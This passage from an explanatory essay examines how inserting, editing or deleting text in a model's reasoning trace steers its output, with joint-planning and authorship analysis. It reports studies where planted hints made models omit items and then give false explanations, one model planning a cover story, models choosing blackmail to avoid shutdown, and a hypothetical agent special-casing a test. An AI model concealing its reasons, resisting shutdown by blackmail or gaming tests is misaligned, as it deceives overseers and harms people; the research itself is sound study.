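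Later experiments altered single figures or names. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) gave two models the same training on running sums, then corrupted one intermediate value in a prefilled trace. Inkling-Small carried the wrong value forward, while Nemotron-3-Super recomputed the true one. Whether an edit changes the later reasoning therefore depends on the model as well as the task. According to *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), small models answer from arithmetic traces mostly by copying numbers from particular positions, which would make them easy to mislead.

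An answer stated in the trace is especially influential. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), four Qwen3 models answered questions after being given the relevant paragraphs. The researchers then replaced the correct answer in each finished trace with the title of a paragraph that did not contain it, and left the paragraphs unchanged. This made 40% to 58% of the previously correct answers wrong, and in 28% to 39% of cases the model gave the planted title. Deleting a step made only 5% to 11% wrong.

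In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) used an edited trace as a literal prompt. They changed one digit in the product of two large numbers and put the altered trace in the user's message, labelled as the model's previous thought. DeepSeek-R1, which could do the multiplication unaided, wrote out a new calculation but ended it with the altered figure. Cui and colleagues then tried three remedies on six word problems, scoring the models from 0.5 for complete resistance to 1 for complete compromise. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.00 without a remedy. It scored 0.83 with a warning in the user's message that the earlier thinking might be wrong, and the same with a statement that it was wrong. When the model's own turn also began with a sentence disowning the earlier thinking, the score fell to 0.50. But in plain multiplication, adding that sentence made DeepSeek-R1 do worse. With so few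 questions, either result could be due to chance.

Models recover from many other edits. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited correct traces from nine open models in seven ways, discarded the later steps and had each model continue eight times. The edits included invented facts, faulty steps and paragraphs from Wikipedia. Nearly all the models still reached the right answer in most continuations, though edits near the start of a trace did more harm.

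The models often noticed that something was wrong. About 15% of sentences in an ordinary trace expressed doubt. That share rose right after most kinds of edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. One model responded to an invented rule about multiples of nine with "Wait, no, that's not quite right". It treated the rule as a claim to check, which is not how a model normally treats an instruction. The chance to check probably explains much of the difference from the Qwen3 experiment, where the edit came after the reasoning finished and the model only had to answer.

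### Planted commands

A model has less to check when the text inserted into its trace is a command rather than a claim. For *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, researchers wrote 50 requests for lists in which models almost always include a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They planted a hint in the trace telling the model to leave that item out, then let it continue.

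They used two kinds of hint. Extreme hints gave hatred of humans as the reason, and plausible hints gave a milder one, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Three open models answered every request 100 times without a hint and 100 times with each kind, for a total of 45,000 answers. Afterwards, the researchers asked the models why they had left the item out and counted how often the models disclosed the hint.

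| Model | Item included, no hint | Item included, extreme hint | Item included, plausible hint | Hint disclosed, extreme | Hint disclosed, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The hints affected DeepSeek-R1 least. Plausible hints lowered its inclusion rate by 56 percentage points, less than the 73 to 92 points that the researchers give as the overall range. The hints also worked on lists of three and eight items.

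This is strong evidence that a sentence in a trace can act as an instruction. But these lists are a matter of opinion, so a model that leaves out Einstein has made no error that it could catch later. If someone planted a bad idea in the billing agent's trace, the agent would have more chances to catch it, because the user's request, the code and the test results could all contradict it.

### The same words in the user's message

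The researchers also put the same hint in different places. They asked DeepSeek-R1 for the five most important American presidents and told it, in abusive language, to leave out Abraham Lincoln. The model left Lincoln off the list each time.

The model described the hint differently depending on where it was placed. When the hint was in the user's message, the model wrote in its trace that the user wanted Lincoln excluded, and it later told the user "you explicitly instructed me". When the hint was in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the model referred in its trace to something in "the assistant's think section". When the hint was inserted in the trace itself, the model wrote "This is my own decision".

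That last phrase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was copying the hint, which contained the words "This is not the user's request, but my own decision". But the first version put the same words in the user's message, and the model still credited the user. So where the hint was placed did affect whom the model named as the source, at least for one model and one question.

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports a similar comparison. Models had to carry out a main task and ignore stray instructions hidden in the accompanying data. The researchers put a reminder to do so in the user's message, a first-person version of it at the start of the trace, or both. R1-Qwen-32B ignored 34.8% of the stray instructions with neither, 46.2% with the reminder in the user's message, 50.2% with the sentence in the trace and 66.4% with both.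 QwQ-32B ignored 22.2%, 36.2%, 31.4% and 43.4% in the same order, so for this model the reminder worked better in the user's message. A sentence in the trace can therefore add to the effect of a prompt, but it is not always more effective than one.

The researchers also addressed the model in the second person inside its trace, and in their safety tests this worked about as well as using the first person. If inserted text worked only because the model took it for its own thought, "you should" ought to have worked less well than "I should".

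Placement experiments are hard to interpret because a sentence in the trace has a different label from one in the system prompt and also comes later in the text. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) separates the two effects by moving a paragraph of advice between the system message, the top of the user's message and the end of it, with everything else fixed. The paragraph's position mattered more than whose message it was in. In the Lincoln example, label and position changed together, so either could account for the difference.

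Style may also affect whom the model attributes text to. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking depends more on the style of the text than on the tags around it. The Lincoln hint was in the first person throughout, but the model still attributed it to the user when it came in the user's message, so style does not always determine the attribution.

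### Asking the model why

In the table, the three models disclosed following an extreme hint in only 8% of cases on average. They usually gave another reason, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields.

The paper's definition of disclosure has a flaw, however. An answer counted as disclosure only if it repeated the hint's reason and attributed that reason to the model's own decision process. Suppose a model replied that a sentence in its trace, which it had not written, gave pseudo-scientific groups as a reason to leave out Einstein. That answer would be correct, but it would count as concealment under the definition.

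The researchers may not have applied this rule. They instructed the judge model that scored the answers to check only whether each answer acknowledged the hint's influence and matched the reasoning, not whether the model claimed the reasoning as its own. In the Lincoln example, they classed the reply that blamed the user as disclosure, which the strict definition would rule out. When they checked the judge against three human annotators on 500 answers, it agreed with the majority 93.6% of the time. This shows that the judge and the annotators sorted answers similarly, but not that the categories separate honest models from dishonest ones.

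The questions could also have lowered the rates. According to the description of the method, the researchers asked for an explanation when the model had left the item out, but according to the description of the experiment, they asked after all 30,000 answers with a hint. If they asked every time, many questions rested on a false premise, because DeepSeek-R1 had kept the item in 44% of its answers under plausible hints. If none of those answers counted as disclosure, its disclosure rate among genuine omissions would be about 63% instead of 35%.

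A model can report a hint only if it can see it, and chat software for reasoning models often removes old traces before the next turn. In one published example, DeepSeek-R1 recalled its "personal resentment toward humanity" in its trace for the follow-up question, so the planted text, or the trace that followed from it, must have been visible. Qwen3-235B also disclosed 18% of the extreme hints, and it could hardly have guessed such a reason. Both facts suggest that the researchers kept the traces in view, but the paper does not state this for all the follow-ups. Wherever a trace was missing, the model would have failed to report the hint because it could not see it.

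In that example, DeepSeek-R1 planned a cover story and wrote that "the user must never know". According to the system prompt, the user could not see the trace, and the hint presented hatred of humans as the model's own motive. The model may simply have kept playing the part set out in the inserted text. The researchers interpreted the behaviour as systematic concealment, partly because Qwen3-8B's internal activity while it gave false explanations resembled a pattern linked to sycophancy. That resemblance would also fit a model smoothing over an awkward question.

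Even so, many of the explanations were false, no matter who wrote the hint. One false explanation was that Einstein's main work came too early in the century to count. A reviewer who asks the billing agent why it repaired the rounding function should not expect it to mention the person's sentence, even if that sentence is why it did.

### Gentler sentences

People who edit traces often want to raise a doubt without giving an order. Macar and colleagues tested such edits in the scenario where an office assistant faces shutdown and could blackmail an executive, and in a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted short sentences that expressed doubt, mentioned ethics or consequences, suggested an alternative, called for a pause or questioned the plan. A typical one was "But I'm not sure."

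Some of these sentences were handwritten, and others came from a different model's trace or from the same model's trace in another context. The alternative was to have the model generate a batch of possible next sentences at that point and keep one with the intended meaning.

The handwritten and borrowed sentences barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar whether the researchers inserted sentences at influential or random points in the trace. Sentences written by an agent with access to the model's token probabilities also had smaller effects than resampled ones.

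The immediate effects differed less. The researchers compared the 128 characters before each inserted sentence with the 128 after it, and recorded whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it without changing course, or changed its plan. They did the same for mathematics problems. The table omits the cases where the model acknowledged the sentence without changing course, which make up the rest of each pair.

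| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
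| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the plan changed after 65% of handwritten sentences and 67% of resampled ones, yet only the resampled ones did much to prevent blackmail. One reason is that a new plan can be just as bad. After the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model stopped thinking about the executive's passcode and started thinking about his affair. The researchers give no figures for traces without an insertion, so some of the changes may be ones that normally occur in a long trace.

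The same words typed by a person would have made the same continuations just as likely, so the resampled sentences' advantage can't come from the model having written them. It more likely comes from how well they fitted the surrounding text. In one trace, the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" followed a plain statement that only the executive could start the shutdown, which left little to be unsure about. In another, the model had just imagined the executive's lover getting hold of his passcode, and the resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative," which a person who read the trace closely could also have written.

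In mathematics, the models ignored only 9% of the handwritten sentences, compared with 32% of the resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in mathematics depends less on its context.

### Taking an idea away

Deleting a step gives the model even less direction than a vague sentence does. Macar and colleagues count how many deletions an idea survives, and call this its resilience. Because the idea may return in other words, they look after each deletion for the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the two are similar enough, the idea has survived, and the next deletion starts where it came back.

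Resilience also gives a better way to measure whether an idea matters. Deleting an idea once makes it look unimportant if the model is free to repeat it a few lines later. So the researchers kept only the continuations in which the idea never returned, and compared their endings with those of traces containing the original sentence. They sorted the endings into six groups, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and measured the difference between the two distributions with the standard Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if removing the idea makes no difference to the outcome.

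Deleting statements about the model's own survival had almost no effect on the outcome, with a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Statements that set out a plan were more resilient and affected the outcome more. Someone who only deletes the special case from the billing trace might therefore have to delete it several times, and would do better to replace it with another plan.

### Why the results conflict

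In 2026 another group of researchers compared ways of steering models through their traces and seemed to find the opposite of Macar and colleagues. Their five test situations included blackmail and cheating on programming tasks. In most of them, inserting a fixed steering sentence at random points worked best. Resampling was ineffective in all five. Insertions also added to the effect of a carefully tuned instruction in the user's message.

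Half of the conflict arises because the two groups meant different things by resampling. Macar and colleagues looked for a continuation that expressed a particular thought, such as doubt. The other researchers regenerated the text until warning words, such as "leverage" in the blackmail scenario, were gone. The model could then pursue the same plan in different words, much as one would expect from the resilience results.

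It is harder to explain why handwritten insertions worked for one group and not the other. The task cannot fully explain the difference, since both groups used a blackmail scenario and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The position of the insertions is unlikely to explain it either. Early sentences had the most influence in the thinking-intervention study, but Macar and colleagues saw little effect from handwritten sentences even at the points they judged most influential. The other group succeeded with insertions at random points.

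The number of edits may matter. The second group could insert its sentence several times in one trace, about once in each tenth of the trace. Macar and colleagues measured single insertions. But repetition is not always necessary, because one hint was enough to remove Einstein from most lists.

Wording could explain that result. "I must avoid Einstein" states a decision, whereas "But I'm not sure" only raises a doubt, and the model can still go ahead after it. Many of the second group's insertions were also firm statements, such as that the model was not being tested. The blackmail case is less clear. The instruction they tried in the user's message was only to think about what was ethically right, and if the inserted sentences were equally mild, repetition would be the better explanation.

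This is conjecture until someone varies one factor at a time. Researchers could take a fixed set of blackmail traces and insert either "But is this ethical?" or "I must not threaten anyone", once in some copies and at regular intervals in others. Also testing a resampled sentence of each kind would show how much of the effect comes from the sentence fitting its context.

### How far the comparison with a prompt goes

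When predicting what the model will write next, it is reasonable to treat an inserted sentence as a prompt, because its effect depends on what it says, not on who wrote it. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) demonstrates this with an image generator that writes out its reasoning before it draws. The researchers replaced that 131-word reasoning with one sentence from another model that had never seen the generator. The images scored 1.24 for consistency with the request, compared with 1.27 for the generator's own reasoning. Filler of the same length as the original scored 0.83, slightly below the 0.88 for no reasoning at all. An image generator is very different from a coding agent, but both depend on the text in their context in the same way.

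The comparison is less apt for authority. Developers train models to give instructions different weight depending on whether they come from the operator, the user or a document. A sentence in the trace has no such rank. The model may follow it as a decision already made, or question it as a mistake, as the models in the study by von Recum and colleagues did with invented facts. A user who wants to be sure that the agent treats a rule as binding has good reason to put it in their own message as well.

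An inserted sentence also comes partway through the trace, after text the model has already written, whereas a prompt comes before the first step. The same words may settle the question in one trace and be out of place in another, so their effect is harder to predict than that of a standing instruction.

In the billing trace, the person's sentence has most of the features that seem to make insertions work. It is specific, comes early, follows naturally from the rounding error in step 1, and agrees with what the user wants. A reviewer could check how well the prompt reading fits by running the task many times with the sentence in the trace and many times with the same request in the user's message. If the agent returns to the special case equally often in both, the reviewer can read its later steps as a response to any other instruction. If it returns more often when the sentence is in the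 trace, it is giving the sentence less weight than it would give a user's request.

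## The edited trace as a joint plan

The billing trace is a joint plan only if it settles what the person and the agent will do and they act on it.

### What makes a plan shared

The philosopher Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds shared plans out of individual ones. Someone who plans to visit their sister in Boston next month can leave most of the details open. Even so, they now have to find a way of getting there, they can rule out a ticket to Paris, and they have reason not to reopen the question unless they learn something new. On Bratman's account, two people share an intention to go to Boston together if five conditions hold:

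- Each intends that the two of them go.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the boot of a car.
- Each intends that their sub-plans mesh, so that both can succeed, and that they respond to each other along the way.
- Each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does, other things being equal.
- All of this is largely out in the open, so that each can know it about the other (philosophers call this common knowledge).

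Strangers on a crowded pavement adjust to one another to avoid colliding, but they are not walking together, because they lack these intentions. Bratman notes in *Faces of Intention* (1999) that people often report a shared intention by talking about what "we" are going to do. In a trace, the word is poor evidence of a shared intention, because models also write "we" when they solve a mathematics problem alone.

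### The billing trace against these conditions

Sub-plans can clash even in a trace that reads smoothly. Suppose the person wants to release the fix this afternoon without touching the other programs that call the rounding function, but hasn't typed that anywhere. If the agent decides to change the format of the number the function returns, those programs will break. Bratman's lecture slides allow for sub-plans that don't mesh yet, as long as each party intends that they should, and that intention can guide the bargaining. An edited trace is a reasonable place to bargain because the person can answer the agent's proposal with another edit.

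An edited trace is a joint plan only if the person and the agent respond to each other. The agent's later steps depend on the person's sentence, since the model computes them from it. The person responds to the agent only if they keep reading. Someone who makes one edit and then stops reading has given the agent an instruction rather than planned with it.

A silent edit fails the condition of openness, because nothing marks the sentence as the person's. The agent also cannot learn that the person has since abandoned the repair unless someone adds that to its input. The second condition may also fail, because the person got the repair into the trace by overwriting the agent's own proposal, which is closer to the car boot case than to an invitation.

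The software could fix much of this by adding a note that the user has replaced a step. It could also show the old step, as Yoo's conversational design does, but keeping the rejected proposal in context may make it harder for the model to abandon.

### Whether a model can commit itself

One objection is that a plan binds the people who share it, and a language model can't be bound. The agreement affects the model's output only while the text is in its context, the model loses nothing by breaking the agreement, and the next sentence may change what it does. A driver who types a destination into a navigation system doesn't share a plan with it, even though the system finds the route.

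A defender of the joint-plan reading can reply that Bratman identifies a shared intention by what it does, which is to coordinate the parties' actions and planning and give them a framework for bargaining. He offers his five conditions as sufficient, and allows that other psychological mechanisms could serve the same functions. He also separates shared intention from obligation. The members of a string quartet could all insist that they owe one another nothing and still play together, because their connected plans and their skill explain the coordination. A model's inability to make a binding promise would then not by itself rule out a joint plan. The reading would depend instead on whether the model finds means to the agreed goal, drops options that conflict with it, and keeps that goal until it learns something new.

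Researchers can test all three by resampling, and the evidence on the last is discouraging. Wang and colleagues found that models more readily abandon planted positions they don't favour, and Macar and colleagues found that deleted ideas often return. An agent may therefore be least likely to stick to a plan where it departs from the agent's own habits, which is where the person most needs the agent to follow it.

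The reply also extends Bratman's theory beyond the human planners it describes. Bratman assumes that planners are open to criticism when their plans are inconsistent, and it is unclear whether that assumption makes sense for a model. The reply also leaves open how much bargaining would distinguish an agent from a navigation system. But a reviewer can set these questions aside, because they want to know what the agent will do under an agreed plan and whether it did it, and the functional version of commitment is enough for that.

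### A plan with three contributors

*Co-FactChecker* treats the trace as a scratchpad that an expert and a model share. Its users are fact-checkers, who often assess partly true claims and choose between labels such as "mostly false" and "missing context". A search module gathers evidence, and the main model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, writes a trace, a label and a short explanation. The expert reads these and comments in ordinary language. In one example, the model had based arguments on an inauthentic source and failed to distinguish a ban on assault weapons from a ban on all guns.

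An editor model with only 3 billion parameters then uses each comment to remove a step, change a step, or add guidance at the end of the trace. For changes and guidance, it drafts several versions and a separate scoring model picks one. The main model continues from the edited trace and produces a new label and explanation, which the expert can comment on again.

The finished trace therefore has three contributors. The expert supplies judgement, the editor, a small model, turns it into steps, and the main model writes the rest. A sentence in the trace may be the editor's paraphrase of something the expert said, in wording the expert never approved.

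Unlike the billing software, the system keeps the steps after an edit unless the editor changes them too. This preserves useful work, but it can also keep a later step that relied on the mistake, as in the experiment with locked log files.

### Why deleting a mistake can beat discussing it

*Co-FactChecker* includes a theorem about the advantage of editing over dialogue. Let s be the text in front of the model when it decides, and L(s) the expected loss, which measures how bad its decisions are on average. Let e be a mistaken step that the decision relies on, and L* the lowest loss achievable from any text that leaves e out. The main assumption is that, as long as e remains in view and has any influence on the decision,

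L(s) ≥ L* + β, where β > 0

In a dialogue, the expert can only add text, so the mistake stays in the text and the loss can never fall below L* + β. An editor can delete the mistake and, with the right edits, bring the loss down to L*. More informative feedback doesn't remove this difference. Suppose the best trace without the mistake gave a wrong label 20% of the time and β was 5 percentage points. Then even the clearest explanation in a dialogue couldn't bring the error rate below 25%.

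This follows almost immediately from the assumption, so the argument depends on whether a mistake left in the trace always does harm. The researchers defend the assumption on the grounds that reasoning models rarely retract what they have written. They propose measuring a step's influence by removing it and checking whether the decision changes, but the change could be for better or worse. A model that reads why step 2 was wrong might avoid the same mistake later and do better than a model that never saw it. Most of the models that von Recum and colleagues tested also reached the right answer with a faulty step still in their traces.

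The theorem compares the best possible outcome of each method. It doesn't show that a typical edit beats a typical conversation, since an editor can delete the wrong step. It also assumes that the available edits can produce the best trace that doesn't contain the mistake. The researchers note that the theorem doesn't cover chat software that drops old traces before the next turn. Even in such software, the model's earlier answer may still repeat the mistake.

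### What the tests found

The researchers tested the system on ExClaim, a set of 987 claims from four fact-checking websites, and on AmbiguousSnopes, a set of 172 claims that are neither wholly true nor wholly false. They scored the labels by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model applies a label wrongly or misses a claim that should have it. They scored each trace by how well it agreed with the article that professional fact-checkers published about the claim.

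| Method | Label F1, ExClaim | Label F1, AmbiguousSnopes | Trace agreement, ExClaim | Trace agreement, AmbiguousSnopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Dialogue | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Added guidance only | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| All three kinds of edit | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

In these tests, another language model stood in for the expert and was given the published fact-check. The first row therefore compares a model working alone with a model helped by one that has the answer. The comparison between dialogue and editing is fairer, because both used the same stand-in. Editing led by 0.04 on each set, but the 95% interval for that lead ran from −0.04 to 0.12 on ExClaim and from −0.001 to 0.14 on AmbiguousSnopes. Both intervals include zero, so the tests don't establish that editing gives better labels than dialogue.

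The row for added guidance does not fit the theorem well. Guidance alone leaves every mistaken step in view, as dialogue does, yet the labels improved at least as much from dialogue to guidance alone as from guidance alone to full editing. Much of the apparent benefit of editing may come from something other than deletion, such as keeping all the reasoning in one trace. These differences are also small, and the researchers give no intervals for them.

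The lead over dialogue also shrank as the main model grew. On AmbiguousSnopes, it fell from 0.08 with a 14-billion-parameter model to 0.02 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Larger models may be better at setting aside a mistake once someone has pointed it out, in which case β would be smaller for them.

The trace scores, which look more impressive, measure the quality of the argument, and a trace can match the experts' article closely without reflecting how the model chose its label. The tests are also partly circular, because the stand-in read the article and commented on the trace, the editor wrote those comments in, and the researchers then compared the result with the same article. An editor who pasted in the whole article would presumably score very well and leave a reviewer with no evidence about the model. Dialogue was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers scored only the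 last of its several traces. When they joined the traces from all the turns and summarised them, dialogue's score on ExClaim rose from 0.23 to 0.32, and the gap fell from 0.13 to 0.04.

Two experts from fact-checking organisations and three researchers in the field tried both methods. They generally preferred editing and found that it left a coherent overview they could reuse. In dialogue, the model sometimes lost track of the claim. With only five people, these findings are preliminary.

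One participant found dialogue easier and realised only after a couple of rounds that the system was revising the existing trace in response to their feedback, although the written instructions had explained this. Until then, they were helping to write a document without knowing it, so common knowledge can fail on the human side as well as on the model's. A participant also reported that the editor had misread their feedback and made the wrong changes, after which the reasoning was hard to fix. The researchers conclude that users need a way to inspect edits. Without one, the expert has agreed only to their own comment, not to the changes the editor made in response.

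### Trees, graphs and tracked changes

Other systems let people work on the steps more directly. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes HIPPO, which displays a trace as a tree of topics. Users can add, rewrite or delete parts of the tree, and the system pauses for their input on points that depend on their circumstances, such as a travel budget. It then puts the edited text back between the tags that mark the model's reasoning, and the model answers from there.

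Sixteen people used HIPPO and a plain editable trace to think through everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who takes advantage of their hospitality. On a seven-point scale, they rated their sense of control 5.75 on average with HIPPO and 4.19 with the plain trace. They rated their satisfaction with the answer 6.06 with HIPPO and 5.50 with the plain trace, a difference that could be due to chance.

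People rarely edited the tree unless the system asked them something. With the plain trace, only four people typed in their own experiences or opinions, and one participant said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Much of the mutual responsiveness therefore came from HIPPO's questions. Because people edited so little, an untouched step may be one the user approved of or one they barely read.

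HIPPO highlights the parts of the tree that correspond to each sentence of the answer. Pang and colleagues point out that these links are based on similarity of meaning and don't show what caused the answer, even though they look like explanations. They also acknowledge that traces may be unfaithful. A financial analyst who later used HIPPO to think about buying a company didn't require it to show what caused the answer, and called the result "essentially a plan for me to consider".

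*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) turns the trace into a graph. A user can flag a step, prune it and everything that follows from it, or graft on a new one. In one problem, the model correctly counted 98 legs on a farm's cows and chickens, then added two for the farmer. The user pruned that step and kept 98. The software labels a grafted step as user-provided, which helps anyone who reads the graph later. But it builds the next prompt by joining the text of the accepted steps to the new one, so the model apparently never receives the label.

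With this help, Llama-2-70B's accuracy rose from 74.8% to 91.7% on school mathematics and from 68% to 92% on planning problems. These are results for a person and a model together. People in the comparison group could only accept an answer or ask for a new one, so the study can't show whether editing works better than conversation. Trust also rose, from 2.8 to 4.6 out of 5. Users may trust an argument more because they helped write it, whether or not their changes were right. Pather and colleagues warn that a user could steer the model towards a wrong answer they already believe.

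*Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets users revise a trace as they would a document with tracked changes. The software compares the original and edited traces, puts the user's changes in bold, shortens the text before them and removes most of the text after them. A second model condenses the result, which is given to the main model with the original question as a new prompt. The main model then writes a whole new trace, so its reasoning and the agreed corrections are in separate texts.

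Zhou and colleagues added the condensing step because a lightly edited trace could resemble the old one so much that the model repeated its mistakes even after a correction. On 20,000 difficult science and mathematics questions, the main model got 54% right unaided. After one round of correction, it reached 65% with dialogue and 75% with their method. An automated agent with access to the solutions made most of the corrections.

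They also found a drawback to this responsiveness, which is that the model may follow a user's mistaken correction and construct a justification for it. If the person wrongly told the billing agent that the rounding was fine and the fault was in the tax table, an agent that went along with this would produce a coherent but incorrect plan that both parties appeared to endorse. Pather and colleagues suggest that a model could "push back" when a change contradicts what it has learned. That would bring the exchange closer to the bargaining in Bratman's account, and a reader could put a little more weight on the agent's agreement if it sometimes refused.

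### Written plans in coding agents

Some coding agents write their plan in a separate document. In Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the agent asks questions, studies the code and drafts a plan, which the user can edit in chat or as a text file before clicking to build. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar process, in which the agent can read but not modify files while it prepares a plan for approval. JetBrains presents the approval as an agreement. Once the user confirms the plan, the company's agent, Junie, goes ahead with the "agreed-upon scope and decisions".

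Such a plan is separate from the model's raw trace, and readers need not mistake it for a record of reasoning. The agent writes it for the user, who knows its purpose. These tools therefore bring the user and the agent closer to common knowledge about the text than a silent change to a trace does.

They can also keep better records. According to Anthropic's course material for its coding agent, Claude cannot edit files until an engineer accepts the plan, and the log records the plan, its revisions and who accepted it. A technical lead or architect must approve the plan for work that an organisation classes as higher risk.

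Accepting a plan is different from approving the actions that carry it out. In the manual mode described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In the automatic mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. A person may therefore have approved the plan without looking at any of the actions.

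An agent can also work from the wrong version. In *Models ignore manual plan edits*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user describes correcting some file paths in a saved plan. When they gave the full plan to a second agent and asked it to carry out one item, it put the files in the old locations. The software may have passed on an outdated copy. A single complaint doesn't show how common this is, but it does show that a reviewer who has the final plan file also needs to know which version the agent received.

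### Checking the plan against what happened

A joint plan can be good evidence of what each party proposed, what the person approved, and what the agent later followed, but each needs its own record. Showing who proposed what requires the drafts, because the final text doesn't preserve that information. Showing approval requires a log that ties a named person's approval to a particular version. Yoo's design includes an approval step by instructing the model never to give a final answer until the user has explicitly confirmed the steps. Showing what the agent followed requires a record of its actions that doesn't depend on its own account of them.

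The check works best if the plan makes commitments that someone can verify. The sample plan in Anthropic's material lists the files that will change, the order of work, and the tests and screenshot that will prove the result. A plan for the billing agent could commit it to changing only the file with the rounding function, adding no code specific to one invoice, and running all the tests at the end. A reviewer could then compare the list of changed files with the plan, search the new code for the invoice number, and look in the command log for a full test run after the last change. If the agent only reports that all the tests passed, the reviewer still has to verify that report.

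Some commitments are more informative to check than others. Passing the original test does little to distinguish a repair from the special case. Running the function on invoices outside the test distinguishes them better. If the log still contains the agent's first proposal, the reviewer knows which shortcut to look for.

Plans leave details open, so an action the plan doesn't mention may still be consistent with it. If the agent writes a small helper function inside the agreed file, it is filling in a detail, whereas adding the special case would break the plan. Changing a second file would also break the plan, but the agent may have a good reason, such as finding the same rounding error there. In that case, the record should show that the agent reported what it found and that the person approved a revised plan before the agent went ahead.

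Even if the agent followed the plan exactly, that doesn't show why it did so. Bratman points out that two people can share an intention to go to Boston for different reasons. The person may want the rounding function repaired because customers are getting wrong bills, while the agent repairs it only because the sentence is in its trace. Their agreement and the resulting work would look the same as if they shared a reason.

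## Who counts as the author of a step

Someone who asks who wrote "I should repair the rounding function" may want to know who produced the words, whose idea the repair was, or who takes responsibility for it. For an ordinary letter, these are usually the same person. In a jointly written trace they can be different, and the three questions matter to different people. A reviewer estimating whether the agent tends to cheat needs to know who produced the words, because only text the model wrote has a likelihood ratio of its own. A team deciding whether the agent can work alone needs to know whose idea the repair was. If the repair breaks another program, the team's manager will want to know who took responsibility for it.

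Who produced the words depends only on whether a person typed them or a model generated them. Whose idea it was depends on where the content came from, and often on what the model would have written otherwise. A party stands behind a step by treating the step as its own, in words or actions. It can do so long after the step appeared, and several parties can stand behind the same step.

### Six hard cases

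| Case | Who produced the words | Whose idea it was | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person types the sentence the model was about to write | The person | The person's, though the model would have had it too | The person |
| A person paraphrases a model's step | The person | The model's, if the meaning survives | The person |
| An editor model words a person's objection, as in *Co-FactChecker* | The editor model | The person's | The person for the objection, nobody yet for the wording |
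| A person deletes a step and the model writes a different one | The model | The model's, within what the person would accept | Unclear |
| The model later repeats an inserted step | The person, then the model | The person's, unless the model would have got there anyway | The person, and possibly the model |
| The model argues against an inserted step | The person for the step, the model for the objection | The same | The person |

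In the first case, the person is the author of the sentence because they wrote it in this trace. The model would have written the same thing a moment later, but that is a fact about the model in general.

A paraphrase that seems only to tidy the prose can change the idea. Suppose the person shortens "return the total the test expects" to "handle this invoice separately". The new wording could describe a legitimate exception for an unusual customer, and the agent may continue as if it did.

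A person who only deletes text adds no words to the trace but can still determine its final proposal. An agent can also argue against an inserted step and then carry it out. A reviewer must then decide whether to give more weight to what the agent wrote or to what it did.

### Adopted statements in US law

Courts have long had to decide when someone has made another person's words their own. US courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the current hearing and offered to prove what it asserts. Under Rule 801(d)(2)(B) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a statement is not hearsay if it is offered against an opposing party who "manifested that it adopted or believed to be true" what it says. Under North Carolina's parallel rule, according to the UNC School of Government, a person can adopt a statement through an affirmative act or statement of their own, or by staying silent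 when the circumstances call for a response.

A signature is a clear affirmative act. In the Eighth Circuit's *Pillsbury Co. v. Cleaver-Brooks* (1981), Nichols had signed every page of a serviceman's report. He testified that by signing he was not vouching for what someone else had told the serviceman in conversations Nichols had not attended. The court cited its earlier ruling that a person can adopt a statement without personal knowledge of the facts.

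Silence is harder to interpret. The advisory committee's note to *Rule 801* (2010) explains that silence can count as an admission on the theory that a person would have protested if the statement were untrue. The committee thought this inference fairly weak in criminal cases, because a suspect may be following a lawyer's advice. It also worried that treating silence this way gives people an unusual opportunity to manufacture evidence. Someone who can type into a trace could manufacture evidence by inserting "I will special-case the test" and then pointing out that the agent never objected.

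The rule applies to models only by analogy, since it defines a statement as a person's assertion. Its purpose also differs from a reviewer's. According to the committee, courts admit such statements because of how the adversary system works, and require no guarantee that they are trustworthy. Adoption therefore determines who can be held to a statement. An engineer who signs off on a finished trace is in much the same position as Nichols. The signature is good evidence that the engineer accepts the text, but no evidence of how the agent reached its decision.

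### Otto's notebook

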